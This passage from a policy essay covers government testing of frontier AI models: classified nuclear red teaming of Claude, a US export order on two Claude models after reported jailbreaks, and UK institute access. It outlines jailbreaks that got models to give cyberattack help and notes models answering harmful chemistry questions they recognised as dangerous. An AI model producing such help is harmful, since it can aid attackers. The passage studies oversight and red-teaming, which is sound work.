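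But the institutes did not compare what a criminal could do with each model. Ordinary customers get the American models with their filters on, whereas anyone who downloads Kimi K3 can try to remove its safeguards. The practical difference in danger may therefore be smaller than the difference in scores, and Kimi K3 may even be more dangerous for some tasks.

For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards on, but ran GLM-5.2 as bare weights, without any filters that Z.ai may apply to its own service. The American models answered fewer sensitive biology questions than GLM-5.2. This comparison is useful to someone deciding whether to download the model, because a downloaded copy comes without those filters. It may understate the safeguards on Z.ai's hosted service, which CAISI did not test.

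### China's response and its own tests

The Chinese government has responded to foreign restrictions on DeepSeek mainly by defending its record on data. In February 2025 a foreign ministry spokesman said China had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally, and accused other countries of stretching the idea of national security. His denial did not cover what China may legally require, and the country's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist the state's intelligence work.

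Chinese institutes also test American models. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a study of risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception in models from both countries. The laboratory concluded that none of the models had crossed its "red lines", the thresholds at which it considers a risk intolerable. DeepSeek's *Nature* paper also compared R1's safety with that of American models.

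CAISI needed no permission to download GLM-5.2, and a Chinese institute can download an American open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, and test it in the same way. It cannot do this with the strongest American models, because their weights are secret. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so an institute in Shanghai would need special permission from the developer, and possibly from the American government, to test their closed models.

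## Testing AI models for nuclear-weapons knowledge inside classified networks

CAISI could publish so much about Chinese models because their weights and many of the test questions were public. Tests for nuclear-weapons knowledge can be far less open. To judge whether a model has revealed something dangerous, testers need to know the correct answer, which American law usually makes secret. The model therefore has to be brought inside the government's security boundary, the set of computers and people with security clearances within which protected information must stay.

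The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, runs these tests. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, says that in April 2024 it became the first frontier AI company to take part.

### Information that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes nuclear-weapons information secret by default, whereas most other American secrets exist because an official decided to classify them. The Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing the nuclear material they need, and on using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition applies no matter who produced the information, so lawyers often call Restricted Data "born secret".

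A model trained only on public text might combine scattered facts into an accurate piece of weapons design. Under the wording of the Atomic Energy Act, its answer would be Restricted Data as soon as the model produced it, even if nobody involved had ever seen a secret document. It is unclear whether the courts would accept this. In 1979 the US government won an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb based largely on public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

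Grades on a model's answers can be classified. The Energy Department tells cleared staff not to confirm or deny the accuracy of classified information that appears in public, because doing so would tell outsiders which of several competing claims to believe. Marking a model's answer as correct would do the same. A graded transcript might therefore have to stay classified even if every question came from a public textbook.

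### How Claude came inside the boundary

NNSA experts began by red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, meaning they tried to make the model misbehave. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the pilot later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed the pilot was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

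Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its partnership with Amazon, which operates separate data centres for classified work that are not connected to the public internet. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration have published few technical details, but the model almost certainly ran on machines inside the classified network, because sending a classified question to Anthropic's ordinary servers would have disclosed it to people without clearance.

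The brain-tumour challenge also sent models to the data, but each hospital could approve and upload its own results. On a classified network, an authorised reviewer must clear anything that leaves, and equipment that has processed secrets usually stays under government control. The developer therefore can't simply collect the logs afterwards to see what its model did.

In October 2024 President Biden's national security memorandum on AI made testing models for nuclear and radiological risks a standing task. It gave NNSA 120 days to develop a way to do this quickly and systematically, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. The R Street Institute notes that the plan included classified and unclassified tests and a secure way to transfer models. According to AIP, the Energy Department also had to report to the president every year on AI's nuclear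 risks, while CAISI's predecessor handled voluntary unclassified tests in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical weapons.

### What the agency passed back

After a year of red teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators that help distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the agency wrote the list at a classification level that let the company's team see it.

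Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels emails. The classifier can work outside the boundary because recognising a worrying conversation doesn't require the correct answer to any question.

Testing the classifier was awkward because NNSA couldn't show Anthropic its secrets and Anthropic couldn't show NNSA its users' conversations. They used invented prompts instead. Anthropic wrote more than 300 of them, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, based on examples from NNSA. It ran them through the classifier and sent the agency the results. NNSA checked whether the labels were right, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

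In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic doesn't give the mix of prompts, but the figures imply it. All the errors were harmful prompts that the classifier missed, so if h is the harmful share of the test set,

0.052 × h = 1 − 0.962

and h is about 0.73. A set of 300 prompts would then contain about 219 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed 11, and 81 benign ones.

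The classifier raised no false alarms on 81 benign prompts, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%. Even a much lower rate would matter because nearly everyone who asks about nuclear subjects is harmless. If ten out of 100,000 conversations on these subjects were dangerous, a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 1,000 innocent conversations along with nine or ten dangerous ones.

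The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic ran it on some real traffic, which was messier than the invented prompts. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which reviews groups of flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous-looking prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who didn't know it was running.

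The test may also have been somewhat easy. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts to both train and test the classifier. If the training and test prompts were similar, the score would partly reflect how well the classifier had learned one style of prompt.

These figures measure the filter and don't show how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings on Claude's knowledge.

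### Who may see the results

Access to the most sensitive Restricted Data normally requires the Energy Department's Q clearance, which involves a background investigation and is open only to American citizens. The holder must also need the information for their work. Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign citizens, so some of the people who know a model best could not read the transcripts from tests of its nuclear-weapons knowledge.

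The Atomic Energy Act also allows the United States to share Restricted Data with another country only under a formal agreement. The United States can share sensitive weapons-design information only with an ally that has already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Congress added that condition in 1958 with Britain in mind, and the two countries signed the US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement that July. They amended it in 2024 so that it no longer needs periodic renewal.

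The agreement is the obvious channel for sharing the results of AI nuclear-knowledge tests with Britain, though it was not written with AI in mind. It limits exchanges to purposes such as defence planning, assessing enemies' nuclear capabilities and improving the recipient's weapons, so officials would have to justify an AI test under one of them. It mainly serves the two countries' defence and weapons establishments, and AISI's staff would not get access automatically. Neither government appears to have said publicly whether it has used the agreement for AI tests.

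Britain couldn't pass the results on to the other members of the Network either, because the agreement forbids sending American information to a third country without American authorisation. NATO allies receive some nuclear information for planning and training, but not the design secrets that Britain can receive. This limit makes sense because the United States has promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to help countries without nuclear weapons to make them, and a set of accurate questions and answers on weapons design might help them do so.

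### The task force and CAISI's agreements

NNSA has the nuclear expertise, but CAISI is the developers' main contact in government. A task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) connects CAISI with NNSA and other agencies. CAISI's predecessor set up the task force in November 2024 to test models for nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and conventional military risks. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members included the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

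A developer can therefore sign one agreement with CAISI and have its model examined by specialists from several agencies. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that it has since renegotiated them.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the new agreements support testing in classified environments and that developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but NIST doesn't say how many took place on classified networks.

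The Commerce Department soon took down even this short description. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reports that the link to the announcement led to an error page.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. The pause was to last while the government carried out an executive order, signed a week earlier, on testing models' cyber capabilities. The officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its findings within the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account, which relied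 on unnamed sources.

The order also gave the intelligence agencies more control over what is shared. According to a letter from the Republican senator Ted Budd, it set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and the NSA director decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

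In July CAISI still published its report on GLM-5.2 and, with Britain, the assessment of Kimi K3. Both models are Chinese, so the halt may have applied mainly to American ones, or officials may have allowed exceptions. The reports on Chinese models had also become narrower. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship. Khanna (2026) also asked why the government had blocked CAISI's model assessments.

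By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Two former officials said that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader, and its $10 million annual budget was about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

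The rules for the wider testing programme are also secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it. The NSA's deputy director also did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

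### What secrecy protects and what it costs

There is a very strong case for keeping nuclear questions and marked answers secret. They could help someone build a weapon and, as with any test, a developer that saw them could train on them. Even announcing a result can be dangerous, because if NNSA said that one model gave unusually good answers, would-be weapons makers would learn which model to use. NNSA could delay the announcement until the developer had fixed the problem if the model was closed, but a developer can't recall weights it has already published.

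These reasons don't justify withholding everything. The tested model's name, the hours experts spent on it and whether its safeguards were on would reveal little or nothing about weapons. CAISI used to publish many of the cyber results that the 2026 halt put in doubt. It could report a score without publishing a working attack.

The main drawback of testing inside a classified network is that nobody outside it can find the testers' mistakes. The three institutes that tested Llama 3.1 in 2024 found the cause of Singapore's low maths score only by comparing code and logs. NNSA's experts know far more about nuclear weapons than anyone at those institutes, but a faulty setting or an inconsistent marker could still distort their results.

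Other governments also can't reuse the findings. Britain and France have their own nuclear-weapons scientists and could build their own classified tests, at considerable expense. Japan and Canada don't have that option, so they must accept an American assurance or do without one. That assurance is worth less if the agency giving it also has political reasons to favour American companies.

Secret testing can also look like weapons research. Biden's memorandum called for a plan to run classified tests of models' ability to worsen biological threats. According to the Center for Health Security (2024), the plan had to include safeguards against anyone mistaking the tests for offensive weapons development. This matters more in biology than in nuclear work, because biological weapons are banned outright and the United States says it has none.

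### What governments could share instead

NNSA's list of indicators is the best existing example of a sanitised summary. With it, NNSA turned a year of secret work into something a private company could use. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that also includes Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. But Anthropic said other developers could adopt the approach in partnership with NNSA, so a French or Korean company might still need the agency's help.

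Another option is to publish scores and keep the questions private. In October 2026 Scale AI released results from DualChem, a benchmark it developed with CAISI, with 600 questions on chemistry that people could use for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly, while the best scored about 67%. Models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Foreign governments can learn from these findings without seeing the questions, but they can't check the scores.

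Shared methods would help countries that want to run their own tests. On 24 November 2026 CAISI asked for public comments on a draft guide, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for superintelligence, the president's preferred term for AI, and uplift is how much a model adds to what someone could already do. The Network's July 2026 guidance left out uplift studies, so a good American guide would fill a gap. It would also show that CAISI can still publish methods while keeping its results private.

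NNSA could go further by pairing its secret test with an unclassified one on related but harmless skills. It could run both on the same models and, if its reviewers agreed, publish how closely the two sets of scores matched. Japan's institute could then run the unclassified test on a model that NNSA had never tested and estimate the model's score on the secret one. The estimate would be least reliable for a model that had learned one specific secret but was otherwise unremarkable at physics.

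## The American export order of June 2026 on two Claude models

In June 2026 the US government used export law to block foreigners for 18 days from using two models that Anthropic had just released, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The order went further than nuclear secrecy, which limits who can read the results of certain tests but doesn't stop foreigners from using the tested model for other purposes.

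### From the executive order to the shutdown

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Senator Budd read the order's loose wording as also giving the director control over who sees the assessments. Under the voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The order stated that nothing in that section authorised a mandatory licensing requirement.

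Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They have the same underlying capabilities, but Fable 5, the public version, passes questions on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to a different Claude model. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to organisations in Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for finding and fixing software flaws. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme in early June, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

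Within days, the administration learned of a jailbreak. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reportedly got Fable 5 to provide information useful for cyberattacks. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary about it. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and by their account the company refused.

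The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the letter required a licence to provide either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it. Americans in the United States could still have used both, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the two models for everyone that evening and left its other models running.

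On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained until Commerce withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and the model was available worldwide again on 1 July.

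### The security case and Anthropic's reply

Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the cyber capabilities of Mythos 5. The government argued that if a jailbreak could get past them, Anthropic had in effect released Mythos to everyone. David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

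There may have been other reasons for the order. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) cites a Semafor report that officials also suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos 5. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions two more theories: that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, and that the order was part of the administration's feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude.

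Anthropic answered the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also argued that nobody can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to every developer would halt all new releases. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported the company's view of the risk in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

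Britain's AISI had found more than Anthropic's statement suggests. On 9 June Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, wrote that within a few hours his colleagues had developed a jailbreak that made Fable 5 give malicious answers to single questions. After two more days they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task. Davies called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of requests. Anthropic was correct that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but it also said it had not received even a narrow one that led to a harmful result. That is hard to reconcile with Davies's account unless he and Anthropic defined harm differently.

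The government didn't publicly identify a specific threat, so outsiders can't judge how serious the jailbreak was. Even so, the order didn't fit the problem very well, because it left Americans free to use both models, and an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. The order makes more sense as a temporary way to keep foreign intelligence services from using the models, but the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar cyber capabilities.

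### How the letter worked in law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does so through the Export Administration Regulations. Usually, BIS adds an item to a public list, and exporters look up whether they need a licence for a given destination. The list had no entry for models like Claude. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have created one for model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

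Commerce instead sent an "is informed" letter. BIS uses these letters to tell one company, privately and without public consultation, that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction, with immediate effect. It has often used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letters usually name particular customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but the one to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world.

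The letter cited two legal powers, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the American law firm Mayer Brown. One of them, section 744.22 of the regulations, allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave that concern a factual basis. Someone in a friendly country could pass access on to Chinese intelligence, which is an argument for requiring licences for countries that aren't listed, but this risk doesn't explain why Anthropic should need a licence to serve a known British government institute.

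The other power, in section 4817 of Title 50 of the United States Code, allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It suits a new kind of AI model better than section 744.22 does, and it isn't limited to particular countries. But it still covers only exports, re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country, so Commerce had to treat the use of a model as one of these.

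For people inside the United States, Commerce relied on the deemed-export rule in section 734.13 of the regulations. The rule treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. American citizens and green card holders are not foreign persons under the rule, but a Canadian engineer on a work visa is, even after ten years in California.

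Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic could have used the regulations' exception for widely disseminated software. This seems doubtful, because Anthropic had sold access to Fable 5 widely but kept the weights to itself. The exception would fit an open-weight model much better, because its developer has given the software to everyone.

### Whether sending a prompt exports anything

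Customers used Fable 5 through Anthropic's servers, so its weights never moved. Whether exchanging prompts and answers counts as an export depends on what the controlled item is. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the weights, the model's answers and access to the running model as possible controlled items.

The weights fit most easily into export law because they are the technology itself. But a control on the weights alone would not have affected customers, who never receive them.

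The models' answers are more likely to fall under the regulations, which define technology as information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Working instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. However, the letter named the two models rather than any category of answer, and it didn't specify which controlled items the answers would help to make or use. Most of Fable 5's answers are also about ordinary things such as spreadsheets, so a ban on all foreign use would need the further argument that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers, which was the point the two sides disputed.

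The last possibility is that access itself is the export. BIS had taken the opposite view of cloud computing in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In 2009 it treated the supply of computing capacity as a service rather than an export. In 2011 it concluded that a cloud provider didn't need deemed-export licences for foreign staff who might see customers' data while running its servers. In 2014 it took the same approach to software that customers use over a network without downloading it. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that all three were still on the BIS website in June 2026. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.

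The rule on source code causes Commerce another problem. Programmers write source code, and a computer turns it into object code, which it can run but people can hardly read. The deemed export rule covers source code but not object code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code. Harvard Law Review argues that if the chance of reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a deemed export, it shouldn't make giving access to a model one either.

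The comparison could also extend to the weights, which its proponents would not want. Weights are also unreadable and run on a computer, so they arguably resemble object code more than source code. If a court agreed, Anthropic could give the weights to a foreign employee in San Francisco without making a deemed export. Both Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein assume that weights are technology, which would avoid this result, but no court has decided the question.

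Commerce's best reply may be that a foreign company could collect enough answers from Fable 5 to train its own model on them, a technique called distillation, and so reproduce some of Fable 5's abilities without seeing the weights. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The argument has some force against a company that sends millions of prompts, but very little against someone who asks for help with a letter. Testers fall between the two, because a large evaluation also collects many answers from one account. When Britain ran the French cybersecurity benchmark in 2025, it would have collected 130,000 answers.

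Congress has also acted as though existing law doesn't cover remote access. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items covered by the export regulations. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Together with the three opinions, it makes Commerce's reading look like a change in the law, although legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency already has. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the best practical defence of the order, which is that the regulations have always covered intangible technology and that it's safer to stop a possible export first and settle the technical dispute later.

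On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington, DC. It asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that the model fell under a legal protection for "informational materials", which limits the president's power to block trade in things such as books and films. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), an account by Legion's lawyers. The lawsuit ended without a ruling on whether API access is an export, and Commerce could still send a similar letter to another developer.

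### What the order required of testers

The order covered foreign governments as well as companies, and allies as well as rivals. Its effect on a tester depended on where they were, their nationality and whether they handled the weights:

| Tester | If API access is an export | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign institute using the API from abroad | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| Foreign institute with its own copy of the weights | Licence needed | Licence needed |
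| Canadian on a work visa at an American evaluator, using the API | Licence needed, as a deemed export to Canada | No licence needed |
| American at the same evaluator, logging in from Paris | Licence needed, because the use is abroad | No licence needed |
| Foreign researcher at Anthropic who works with the weights | Licence needed | Licence probably needed |

If Japan's institute had wanted to test Fable 5 through the API on 15 June, it could have done nothing to make the test lawful on Commerce's reading, because the exporter needs the licence. Anthropic, as the exporter, would have had to apply for it and would have faced the penalties for going ahead without it. Applications often take weeks, and this order lasted less than three weeks. Keeping the transcripts in Japan or removing personal data from the questions would not have helped, because those steps satisfy data protection law,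 which does not govern who may use the model.

Running the model in Tokyo, often the solution when test data are sensitive, would have been worse, because sending a copy of the weights abroad is the most obvious kind of export under export law.

The institute could instead have sent its questions to CAISI and asked for the scores. American staff could have run the test in the United States, and returning the scores would not have exported the model. But the institute would have had to share its questions with CAISI and trust its marking. Sending the full transcripts might also have been a problem, since an answer that explained how to attack a particular system could itself be controlled technology. In practice, Anthropic's shutdown ruled out this option too, unless CAISI had separate access from ordinary customers.

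The order would have divided an American evaluator's staff by immigration status. An engineer with a green card could have tested the model, but a Canadian without one could not. Even an American would have had to stay in the country to use it, because the letter covered any location abroad. The evaluator would have had to check everyone's nationality and control who could log in to shared accounts. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need such controls. The letter of 26 June eased the restriction slightly by also exempting the trusted partners' foreign employees. A Canadian working for a trusted partner could use Mythos 5 again but still not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

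The order probably had its strongest legal basis, and did the most damage to safety, where it applied to Anthropic's own foreign researchers. Some of them worked directly with the weights, so the doubts about API access didn't apply to them. They also included people who had built the models and knew how to repair the safeguards. For two weeks the order kept them from working on the problem that the government wanted Anthropic to fix. The letter of 26 June exempted them for Mythos 5 but did not change the restrictions on Fable 5.

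### What happened to AISI's access

AISI had already tested both models before the order arrived. Anthropic said that AISI, the US government and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the record of a debate in the House of Lords on 16 June, confirms that AISI had access to Fable and Mythos before their release. The minister told peers that both models were now unavailable worldwide, including in the United States.

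She didn't say whether AISI had kept any access of its own, for example through a testing account. It probably hadn't, because the order made no exception for allied governments and Anthropic said it was removing access for all users. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the restrictions as covering AI safety institutes outside the United States. But neither Anthropic nor the British government appears to have publicly confirmed what happened to AISI's access between 12 June and 1 July.

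Reports conflict on Britain's request for an exemption. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) said on 15 June that Downing Street was still lobbying the White House for one. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that Washington had refused, citing a source close to Trump who told The Telegraph there was "zero chance". The minister's account to the Lords on 16 June supports neither version. She said only that the government was in touch with the Americans, and declined to discuss their decisions on export controls.

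The refusal is plausible, but the only source for it is one unnamed person. It fits with what followed, since the trusted partners of 26 June were all American, according to Chatham House. British users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, at the same time as users everywhere else, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend Mythos access to international partners. The EU had also lost access to Mythos only days after Anthropic offered it.

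AISI's experience could make both outside testers and developers less willing to publish findings that would help other developers fix their safeguards. Davies published the jailbreak on 9 June, and three days later the government withdrew the model over a jailbreak. Judging by the reports, Amazon's finding was the trigger, and it's unclear whether AISI's played any part. But foreign institutes now have to consider that they might lose access to an American model if they publish a flaw in it, and developers that an outside tester's finding might get a product withdrawn.

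### A licensing system without published rules

The government tested Fable 5 before its release, but there was no procedure for clearing a model, so Anthropic had no approval to rely on when officials changed their minds. CEPA, a Washington think tank, overstates what the tests meant when it says the government had "reviewed and cleared" the model.

OpenAI seems to have taken the order into account when it released its new model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June it gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested this. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a wider launch. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks,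 which might prevent some disputes like the one in June.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these events amount to a system of government permission, even though the executive order explicitly avoids one. The centre is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but commentators with other politics have reached the same view. It argues that a request is hardly voluntary when the company has just watched the government shut down a competitor that refused one. The centre accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but it objects that there are no published standards, no judicial review and no role for Congress, which would let a president secretly favour one company over another.

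No law requires a developer to ask for permission, which is the case against calling this licensing. Just Security has argued that the executive order could not lawfully have created such a requirement without an act of Congress. A company that sued might well have won. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and OpenAI hoped to do the same, so neither had much reason to spend months in court while its best model was unavailable. "Licensing" fairly describes how the developers behaved that summer, but the process lacked the published conditions and way to appeal that come with an ordinary licence.

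The framework the order called for might have supplied some of these, but it is still secret. In September the government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Despite the agreement, the White House's cyber office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

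The framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A voluntary arrangement with American developers was unlikely to include Moonshot or Alibaba. As a result, foreign testers can most reliably get the models that the American government controls least.

The executive order gives the US government first access to the strongest American models. A developer that follows it may hold a model back from everyone else for up to 30 days, and the government helps choose who gets access next. Because the threshold for a covered model is classified, an institute in London or Tokyo may not know that it is waiting for one. The order doesn't specify whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner, and AISI reportedly had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September.

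## Britain's institute and the request to test in America first

AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA, but developers give it access voluntarily. No law entitles it to see a model before release, so it had no legal way to object when Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from it in September 2026.

### Access by agreement

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023 so that "the UK and the world are not caught off guard" by progress in AI, according to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. AISI had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024, and late that year it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with its American counterpart. It has since reached agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

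These arrangements are voluntary. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that AISI can't compel a company to share a model unless legislation gives it that power. It also can't stop a release. If it finds a serious flaw, it can tell the developer and publish its findings, but the developer decides what to do.

Developers still have good reasons to take part. They get skilled outside testers, and a government can check for dangers that a company may not be able to recognise. UK AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators have national security expertise that other outside testers lack. It also said it focused on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, so an invitation to AISI signals that a model is important.

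### What AISI receives and where the model runs

AISI often gets more access to models than a paying customer would. In 2025 it tested an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.5. For cyber tests, developers let the institute switch off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so it can see what the model can do without safeguards.

The best public description of such a test is in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), which explains how one went wrong. The test used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. A model can't attack anything by itself, since it only produces text, so the test needs software that turns the text into actions:

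1. AISI's software sends the model a description of the task and of the tools it may use.
2. The model replies with a command, such as an instruction to scan the network.
3. A virtual machine (a simulated computer) in AISI's research environment carries out the command.
4. The software sends the result back to the model, which chooses its next command.

An agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times. AISI says the runs took place in its own environment but doesn't say where the weights were. They were probably on servers run by the developers or their cloud suppliers, with AISI using an API, because the report mentions no local copy. If so, those servers received the text of the test, and AISI's machines carried out the model's instructions.

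The developer then has to protect the weights, and may not do it well enough. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Leaving the weights in America at least avoids creating a second copy to steal. AISI has to protect its login, which would be valuable to a hacker because it gives access to a frontier model with the filters off. It also has to contain the agent's actions, which it failed to do in July.

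### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

In April 2026 AISI was the only non-American body that Anthropic allowed to judge the safety of the first Mythos model. That model was the first to complete a simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and AISI later used the same simulation to test Kimi K3. AISI also tested Mythos 5 before the June export order cut off foreign users.

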